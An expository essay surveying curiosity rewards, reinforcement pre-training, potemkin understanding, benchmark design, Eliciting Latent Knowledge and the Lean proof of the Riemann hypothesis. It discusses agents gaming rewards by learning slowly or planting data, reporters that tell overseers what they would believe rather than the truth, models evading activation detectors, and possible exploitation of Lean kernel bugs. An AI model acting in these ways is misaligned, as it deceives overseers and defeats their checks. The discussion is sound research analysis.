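Information gain and compression progress can differ when the regularity is hard to detect. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, so its beliefs would hardly change no matter how many digits it saw. But a compressor that searched through programs could find the short program that generates them all.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) worked out what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display that shows random digits and colours when it presses buttons, by a rule it already knows. The choice is permanent,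 and the agent can hear the alarm either way.

An agent that maximises prediction error always picks the display, however patient it is. An agent that maximises the count bonus does too if it plans at least 64 steps ahead. An agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine if it has a deadline or values earlier rewards more than later ones. If neither condition holds, it is indifferent, because listening for the alarm forever would yield the same two bits on average as asking at the start.

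### Slow learning, easy patterns and home-made data

An agent could also try to earn more by learning slowly. For compression progress, adding up the rewards over the agent's life gives

total reward = Σ aₜ − L,

where aₜ is the number of bits the observation at time t added to the store when it arrived, and L is the final length of the whole history. (This ignores the length of the compressor the agent started with.) A slow learner ends up with the same L, but its observations cost more bits when they arrive, so its total is higher.

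Suppose 1,000 bits of the same repeating pattern arrive every day, and an agent is rewarded for the bits it saves by compressing them. If it finds the pattern on the first day, it earns 950 and then almost nothing. If it finds the pattern on the tenth day, it has 10,000 bits stored and earns 9,950. Even if a reward loses 10% of its value per day of delay, waiting until the tenth day is worth about 3,855. In Schmidhuber's design, the controller can't make the compressor learn slowly, but it chooses what to look at, so it could put off looking at the clue that reveals the pattern.

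Information gain is safer in this respect. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, its total reward equals, on average, the fall in its uncertainty about the world, and delay can't increase that. Some similar formulas lack this property. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The four bits give 16 equally likely worlds. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 per step, or 3 in total, so the agent earns more by learning less. Under information gain, the complete answer earns 4 bits and the partial one earns 3.

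They prove that total information gain always favours the policy that gathers strictly better evidence, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. For compression progress, they construct an example with two buttons in which one of the best-scoring policies gathers worse evidence than it could have. That result depends on fixing the compressor's description language before choosing the possible worlds.

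The reward can also favor easy patterns. A camera pointed at patterned wallpaper produces far more bits than a table of planetary positions contains, so finding the repeat in the wallpaper could earn more reward than finding Kepler's laws. The reward from one wallpaper soon runs out, and a compressor that has learned how repeats work in general will store the next one in few bits from the start. But there are endless slightly different rules to learn, and the reward for each depends only on how many bits it saves.

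An agent that can write its own data can give itself rules to discover. It could run a short program that prints a million random-looking bits, store the bits without the program, and later receive a reward of nearly a million bits for working out what the program was. Schmidhuber considers it good to create data with new regularities because, on his theory, artists and composers do the same. He writes that he found it extremely rewarding to discover the simple geometry behind two of his own drawings after hundreds of failed attempts.

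Schmidhuber's 1997 system offers some protection against rewarding trivial discoveries. Two modules propose experiments and bet on the results, and the winner gains the reward that the loser gives up. Neither module gains from a pattern that both can already predict, and because one's gain is the other's loss, they can't both accumulate reward from trivial discoveries. A more practical problem arises when language models train on their own output. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that doing this repeatedly without careful selection leads to model collapse, in which the model gets worse.

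### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

In 2025 two groups applied the idea to language models by rewarding a chain of thought if it helped the model predict text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons before predicting the next token of a document, and it receives a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches how the text continues and 0 otherwise. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in which the document itself provides the correct answers, so any text can be used as a source of problems.

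"Reinforcement Pre-Training" started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model selected the tokens that were hard to predict, because most tokens can be predicted without reasoning. The table shows how often the model predicted the correct token.

| Method | Easier tokens | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
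| Original model, no reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The trained model also did better than the original on other tasks. Its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and from 51.2% to 56.3% on a set of problems with checkable answers. It kept its lead on those problems after both models had further RLVR.

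Dong and colleagues say that the method "promotes deeper understanding" and leaves little room for reward hacking, because the reward follows a fixed rule. A fixed rule removes the errors of a learned reward model, but predicting the next token is still a proxy for understanding. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that a text usually has many valid continuations, unlike a mathematics problem with one answer. The best policy under this reward is always to predict the most common continuation, which is correct for 17 × 24, where most writers put 408, but wrong wherever most writers make the same mistake.

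A sample of the trained model's reasoning also suggests a shallower kind of learning. The text is about calculating the length of a vector and breaks off after "go over some". The model's reasoning covers which words usually follow that phrase and how educational materials tend to give steps or examples after formulas, which is sensible but doesn't involve vectors.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a finer reward. If x is the next token, h the text before it and c the chain of thought, the reward is

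r(c) = ln p(x | h, c) − ln p̄(x | h),

where p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated average of the model, made without a chain of thought. A thought that raises the probability of the actual token from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.92, and one that lowers it earns a negative amount. The average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so the best forecast matches the writers' proportions, as in ordinary pre-training.

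They let p̄ lag behind the model partly to prevent reward hacking. But p̄ has no effect on the updates in their algorithm, so the model has no incentive to predict badly when it doesn't think. As in GRPO, the software takes a group, here several thoughts about the same token, and subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. p̄ cancels because it is the same for every thought in the group. As a result, training strengthens the most helpful thought in each group even if the model would have predicted better without thinking at all.

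The table shows average percentage scores on sets of mathematics and science questions, before and after both versions of each model went through the same later training. The smaller model's ordinary version continued pre-training on the same text as its counterpart, and the larger model's ordinary version had seen slightly more text overall than its counterpart.

| Model | Ordinary, before | RLP, before | Ordinary, after | RLP, after |
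|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| 12 billion parameters | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The lead shrank with later training, by half for the smaller model and from 18.5 points to 2.8 for the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound. Later training evidently teaches much of the same thing. The remaining lead is still useful, and extra computation doesn't explain the early gains. In one comparison, ordinary pre-training with the same amount of computation and 35 times as much text reached 38.0%, while their method reached 43.4%. The method also worked on ordinary web pages. With computation matched, it scored 42.9% and reinforcement pre-training scored 35.7%.

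These results show that training a model to think before predicting text also helps it answer questions. De Regt and Hills would count that as some evidence of understanding, since the questions differ from the training task. But as with an outcome reward, neither reward depends on whether the thought is sound. A model can get as much reward for guessing the topic from the author's style as for working out the physics.

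Several later methods build on this work. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pre-training to looped language models, which reuse the same layers several times before producing a token, and concentrates the updates on hard tokens. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) has the model write several tokens at points where it is uncertain. The reward is the average similarity between the model's hidden states for its own continuation and for the real one, so a paraphrase can presumably earn partial credit. This eases the problem that a text can have many valid continuations, but the similarity measure now depends on the model's own representations.

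### Deciding what is interesting

All these rewards arrive after the learner has done the work, but an exploring agent has to choose what to work on beforehand. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes building agents that seek patterns they can currently get better at predicting. Which patterns those are depends on the agent's present abilities, and the agent needs some way to guess where it will improve.

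Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that the best general clue to whether more progress will come is how recently progress last occurred. They consider a search for better explanations of some data, starting with the simplest. They prove that, for data drawn from two very general distributions, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each bit of complexity added since the last one. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Experiments on three simple kinds of computer showed the same trends. An agent that followed this rule would drop a problem after a long stretch without progress, so it would miss the rare regularities that take very long to find.

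In mathematics, researchers have tried to learn a measure of interest directly. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment in which a program forms new definitions and conjectures from old ones. For example, starting from multiplication, it can define divisibility as the existence of a suitable factor. A language model wrote short programs to score how interesting each concept was, and the researchers kept the scoring programs that led to the most discoveries.

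A discovery counted if it appeared on a list of 180 concepts and statements from a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, random exploration found an average of 4.4 of them in a minute. Exploration guided by the best hand-written measure, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, found 8.6. With the best learned measures, it found between 22 and 24, including powers and prime numbers.

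The textbook list reintroduces human judgement, since a measure does well if it leads to what mathematicians already value. The learned measures also had faults. One scored the concept of equality, which is useful early on, far too highly and filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether such measures favor the theorems that mathematicians single out. One test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. A good measure should rank a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field. A random ranking does this half the time.

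| Measure | Listed theorem ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% |
| A language model that reads the statement | 75.9% |
| Features of the statement, the proof and the results it builds on | 78.3% |
| Those features and the language model together | 81.3% |

No single feature did as well as the whole set, and each has counterexamples. A routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. A reformulation that adds no new fact may still be valuable because it shortens many other proofs. Compression progress would reward such a reformulation, unlike a novelty bonus.

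The features could also predict, before anyone had used a theorem, whether mathematicians would single it out. The same kinds of features worked less well for definitions, ranking a main definition above another one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for measures of how much later work used the definition. A new definition makes a theory longer at first and shortens it only if later results need it. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

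## Telling a system that understands from one that appears to

A good way to test whether a system understands a concept it can define is to ask it to use the concept. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to write in one, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that no person would give this combination of answers, and that it casts doubt on the exams people set for models.

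### Exams designed for people

An exam tests a tiny part of what someone who understands a subject can do. Teachers trust exams anyway because people misunderstand things in a fairly small number of ways. If a pupil thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, all his haikus will be wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f: X → {0, 1}. X contains every string relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and examples, and f marks each one valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that no interpretation in F_h other than f* agrees with f* on every question in S.

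The table applies this to haikus, treating a haiku simply as a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about spring | 5-8-5, about spring | 5-7-5, about winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| The pattern is 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any three short lines will do | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-7-5, but never about winter | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

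If people always hold one of the first three interpretations, the question about the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation gets it right. A model with the fourth interpretation would also get it right but would reject every haiku about winter. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

If there are 100 yes-or-no questions about a concept, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible interpretations of it, one for each way to answer them all. A perfect score on an exam of ten of those questions still leaves 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. The exam works for people because they hold almost none of these interpretations. It works for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might hold, includes nothing outside F_h, the set that people might hold. A lookup table that contains only the exam's answers is the extreme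 case of a system that breaks this condition.

A high score still predicts high scores on other questions of the same kind. But people usually take an exam result to mean that someone can do other things too, such as write a haiku, and this inference depends on the assumption about misunderstandings.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested this assumption by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

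| Task | Example | Failure rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 55% | 47% to 66% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The 55% is double the models' actual error rate, which was about 28% of the examples. A model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 100% stand for guessing.

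*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the study for not measuring how often people fail these tasks. Its author still takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. The post gets that range by halving the failure rates for all three tasks, but only the classification rate had been doubled, so the range is too low for the other two.

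The missing comparison is a serious gap, because the researchers assume that people who can define a concept can also use it. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still overlook an example of it. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts might well disagree about some of them. The researchers do give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, such as GPT-4o's failed rhymes.

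Giving one correct definition may also be too easy a test of understanding. The researchers therefore tried requiring several correct classifications as well, but models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further questions.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models agree with themselves. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then had to identify which it had written in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed about as often as the other models at applying the concepts. A model can evidently be consistent and wrong, so agreement with itself is weak evidence of understanding.

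The study tested seven models, all from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated it on models from 2026, so its failure rates may well be out of date. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, but it does require evidence that current models make different mistakes from people.

### Altered questions and repeated trials

Some evidence of this kind comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill.

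Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six right answers the chance is 1, and with five it is only 1/3. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a group gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The table gives the results for four of the 18 models.

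| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. A model with an independent 97% chance on every try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions.

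A model that lacked a whole skill would tend to fail all four questions in a group, but this rarely happens. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 93.8% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its results on the four questions in a group were unrelated, it would get 77% of groups entirely right, and it actually gets 80.5%. Models from different companies also tend to fail the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one question, giving 78 wrong answers to it and 11 to the other three combined.

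These models seem to have the skills, with specific gaps. On Hills's account, such a model would understand the subject incompletely, and three out of four variants would not reveal the gap.

But most of the mistakes are weak evidence about understanding. A judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting keys that overlap on a ring, which a person with poor eyesight might also do. Reasoning at length instead of briefly raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

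Kelly and colleagues also gave the original questions to people, who had no calculators or other tools. On the questions that made it into the exam, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on single tries. The 90.8% partly reflects how the researchers built the exam, since they dropped any original question that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 out of 16.

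Comparing what people and models found difficult is more useful for Mancoridis and colleagues' argument. Among all the candidate originals, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). Models had the opposite order, scoring 98% on the mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on the visual ones. An exam that concentrates on what people find hard would therefore miss much of what models get wrong. But this only shows that people and models make different mistakes, and many mistakes don't come from a wrong interpretation.

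The scores also don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the exam included only questions that at least one of a panel of models from earlier in 2026 had answered incorrectly.

Another way to alter a question is to change a detail in a puzzle that models have probably seen many times. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning when researchers made small changes to familiar puzzles. In Humanity's First Exam, the judge model found this kind of mistake in 8% of wrong answers, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. That is less than 1% of all answers, but the exam wasn't designed around such riddles, so it can't show how often current models would make this mistake on one.

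### Evidence from inside the model

Altered questions can reveal gaps in a model's ability, but not how the model produces its right answers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find that out directly by studying the computations inside the network. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz set out what these researchers would have to find to say that a model has a concept.

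Their main example is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to something in its input. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. They made three checks:

- Sensitivity: the feature was active when the bridge came up, whatever the wording or language, and also when the model saw a picture of it.
- Specificity: it reached its highest values only for this bridge, and was at most weakly active for other bridges or San Francisco landmarks.
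- Causal role: changing the feature changed what the model wrote. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

A probe can establish only the first two, because the model might not use the information that the probe finds. An intervention such as Templeton and colleagues' shows that a feature can affect the output, but theirs set the feature to ten times its maximum, which never happens in ordinary use. Li and colleagues' edits to the Othello network are better evidence in this respect, because changing one square of the network's internal board led it to make moves that fitted the new board.

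Having a concept is the lowest of the three kinds of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish. The highest requires a model to bring many facts under one principle, and as evidence of this they look for a compact circuit that handles many cases the model would otherwise have to memorise. The best evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first appears only to memorise its training examples, then long afterwards quite suddenly begins to get new examples right too. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a short rule.

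Wilkenfeld would presumably call this an increase in understanding. It happens after the network has learned to answer its training examples, so its score on those examples would hardly change.

Beckmann and Queloz warn that a model's better mechanisms don't replace its cruder ones. A model can contain a circuit for a general principle as well as memorised passages and rules of thumb, and any of them may produce a given answer. Finding the circuit shows that the model can use the principle, but to show that it did so for a particular answer, researchers would have to trace how the network produced that answer.

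### Two reporters with the same reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why developers may struggle to find out what a model knows by asking it, even if it does understand something.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owners can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The reporter can use everything the predictor has worked out, but the owners train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

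Two different kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | It is there | It is there | It is there |
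| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Only the third case separates the two reporters, and the owners can't use it in training because they don't know the right answer. If they included it by mistake, they would label it wrongly and reward the human simulator. Next-token prediction has the same problem. For 17 × 24, a model gets a lower loss by predicting how often people write 418 instead of 408.

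The predictor may understand the vault well in all three cases. The human simulator reports a person's understanding of the vault, so the owners learn little about which reporter they have from a question-and-answer test that both pass.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, and every label is right. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

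1. On all the training examples, the truth and the engineer's opinion are the same.
2. A model that reports its own best judgement and a model that predicts the engineer's opinion can therefore both get the highest possible reward.
3. Outside training, there is some code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and there the two models give different answers.
4. A training method that has no preference between equally capable models may produce either one.

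They also prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training and a model can learn to predict them, every model that gets the highest reward will copy the engineer.

The title slightly overstates the first result. The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not that training will usually produce the dishonest model. The inductive biases of real training methods might favour the honest one. The proof also assumes that developers and model divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address how to translate between very different ways of thinking.

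Christiano and colleagues look for a way to make training favour the direct translator. One idea is to penalise complexity. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But if the predictor represents the vault as a vast arrangement of atoms, the dictionary could become very long, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the dictionary became more complex than that model, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

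Another idea is to compare the reporter's answers across cases. Suppose the same kind of tampering happens in two nearly identical situations, and a person could notice it in only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering in that one and deny it in the other. Someone who saw both answers together might become suspicious, even though each looks reasonable alone. Training could penalise such inconsistencies. Because the comparisons would be chosen at random from a huge number, the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent might be to answer truthfully.

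The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers would look consistent under every check a person could apply, rather than the answers a person would believe about one video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story would always pass, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. Finding such a story could take a lot of computation, but the amount depends mostly on how people reason and check, not on the size of the predictor. With a large enough predictor, it might therefore take less computation than translating honestly. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open whether some consistency check would favour the translator.

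*ELK prize results*, about a later competition for solutions, describes a remedy that rewards reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator would presumably give the same answer whenever the video looked the same, whatever had really happened. But a reporter could vary its answers without being any more truthful, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

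Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unusual, because they want one that would still work for much more capable systems. A method they reject could therefore work well in practice. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future training might use feedback from interpretability, which their theorem doesn't cover.

### When the test becomes the reward

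All these tests are more informative when the model hasn't trained on them. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) shows what can happen when a test of understanding becomes the reward. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical test story, one character leaves a room and another then moves an object. The question is where the first character thinks the object is.

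They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three collections of such questions, separately and in every combination. The model received 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for using the required format. They then tested it on new questions from the same collections, on OpenToM, a collection they had kept out of training, and on a different type of question about the conversations in FANToM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the untrained model, which reasoned before answering, and for four of the seven trained versions.

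| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (never trained on) | FANToM lists (never trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on one collection raised the model's score on that collection and barely changed its scores on the others. Even within FANToM, a model that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a false belief was no better at listing which characters knew a fact, although both tasks depend on who heard what. Before training, the model had scored well below 50% on the yes-or-no questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning that its usual answer tended to be wrong.

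The HiToM results are stranger. The benchmark's questions range from what one character believes (first order) to what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes (fourth order).

| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

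A model trained on questions with one, two and three nested beliefs did best on questions with four, which it had never seen. People find questions with more nested beliefs harder, and a model trained only on questions with four became much worse at questions with one. The apparent transfer therefore probably doesn't come from a method for working out beliefs, which should work for one nested belief if it works for four.

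Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model used regularities in the story templates, which may be more predictable in the longer questions. They didn't identify the regularities, and they tested only one small model with 900 examples from each collection. Larger models with more varied training might learn something more general.

The reward in this study depended only on whether the answer was correct, apart from a small bonus for format. A more accurate checker wouldn't have helped, because the proxy was the choice of questions. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a high score on FANToM was much better evidence of social understanding before anyone trained on it. Similarly, training a model against a detector that reads its activations can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to represent the same thing in a form the detector misses.

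### Held-out and changing tests

Keeping questions out of training prevents a model from learning their answers, but Sarangi and Salam's results show that this isn't always enough to test understanding. Their model also did very well on HiToM and FANToM questions it hadn't seen, because they resembled its training questions. OpenToM revealed the problem because its stories and questions were of a different kind. Developers who want to measure understanding need to hold out whole types of task as well as individual questions.

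A held-out test also gradually loses its value if developers use it to choose between models, even if none of the models trained on its questions. With only 136 groups of questions, the consistency score in Humanity's First Exam has a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a model that scores 86%. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions whose errors were independent, the highest score would be about 5.5 points too high on average.

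Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private and publish the other 112. The public questions rank models in nearly the same order as the full set, so developers can use them to find weaknesses. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data probably included the public questions or close copies of them.

They also recommend replacing the questions regularly. New questions bring a test closer to Shieber's examiner, who draws from a set too large to store, and they can target shortcuts the latest models have picked up. But replacing questions makes scores from different years hard to compare, especially if each new set contains only questions that recent models got wrong.

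Varying the questions could also help in training. A shortcut that depends on one set of story templates stops earning rewards when the templates change, and with enough variety, working out what the characters believe might become the easiest way to keep scoring well. Developers would then need another kind of question, kept out of training, to test whether the system had learned to do this.

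## Rewarding explanations by what readers learn

A model can solve a problem without helping anyone else understand it. In mathematics, for example, a program can confirm that a proof is right even if nobody can follow it.

### Correct proofs that people cannot follow

Mathematicians can write proofs as code in a language called Lean. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Developers use the kernel's result as a reward when they train models, called provers, to write such proofs. One prover, Seed-Prover, solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofOptimizer* that this is 16 times as long, by character count, as the same proof in ordinary mathematical language. They blame the reward, which depends only on whether the proof is correct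 and so does nothing to discourage redundant steps.

A much larger example followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes the proof as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean.

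The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run it through several independently written checkers. These precautions are sensible for any proof written by a model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and that some people worry a model would exploit such a bug to collect its reward. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

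Alpöge published the code and a four-page announcement, but no paper that explains the argument. He wrote that the full text ran to over 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) estimates that reading the code at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

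The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the most classical and compelling of the problems for which the institute offers $1 million each. But AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't pay yet, because its rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. Lean's kernel cannot check whether mathematicians understand or accept a proof.

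### What a proof can teach

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston, quoted in Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that the printout isn't what they wanted.

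Avigad holds that understanding mathematics consists of abilities, much as Hills and de Regt do for other subjects. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, find the proof, and find others like it. Mathematicians often check a proof line by line and still feel that they haven't fully understood it.

One of his examples shows how two correct proofs can differ in this way. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, and one proof just multiplies out the brackets:

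(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this, but checking it doesn't show where the right-hand side came from. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares gives another norm, which is also a sum of two squares.

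Lean would accept either proof. But a reader who has understood the second has a good chance of seeing that numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave the same way, because the argument also works with the square root of −2 in place of i. Asking readers about a² + 2b² would be a fair test of what they learned from each proof.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to serve its purpose. They think proofs are special because a mathematician can, in principle, check one alone instead of trusting someone else. For most of history, proving a new result also meant grasping the ideas that make it true.

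Their point about taking someone's word seems weaker than their point about ideas. Dozens of people have compiled Alpöge's code themselves, and the kernel that checks it is simple enough for a person to read, but running the checker again doesn't supply any ideas. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said a year earlier that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, and didn't care whether one existed. People can reasonably disagree about the word "proof", but the theorem is proved, and it isn't yet clear whether anyone will learn from the proof.

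Many mathematicians expect readable accounts to follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) had passed on a similar prediction that people would produce enlightening versions of hundreds of AI-written papers from OpenAI, but that this would take time. The same post mentions someone who asked Claude for a better-written version of one of these papers and got it, so current models can evidently write more clearly when asked. Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion", which includes finding the right proof to replace the first one.

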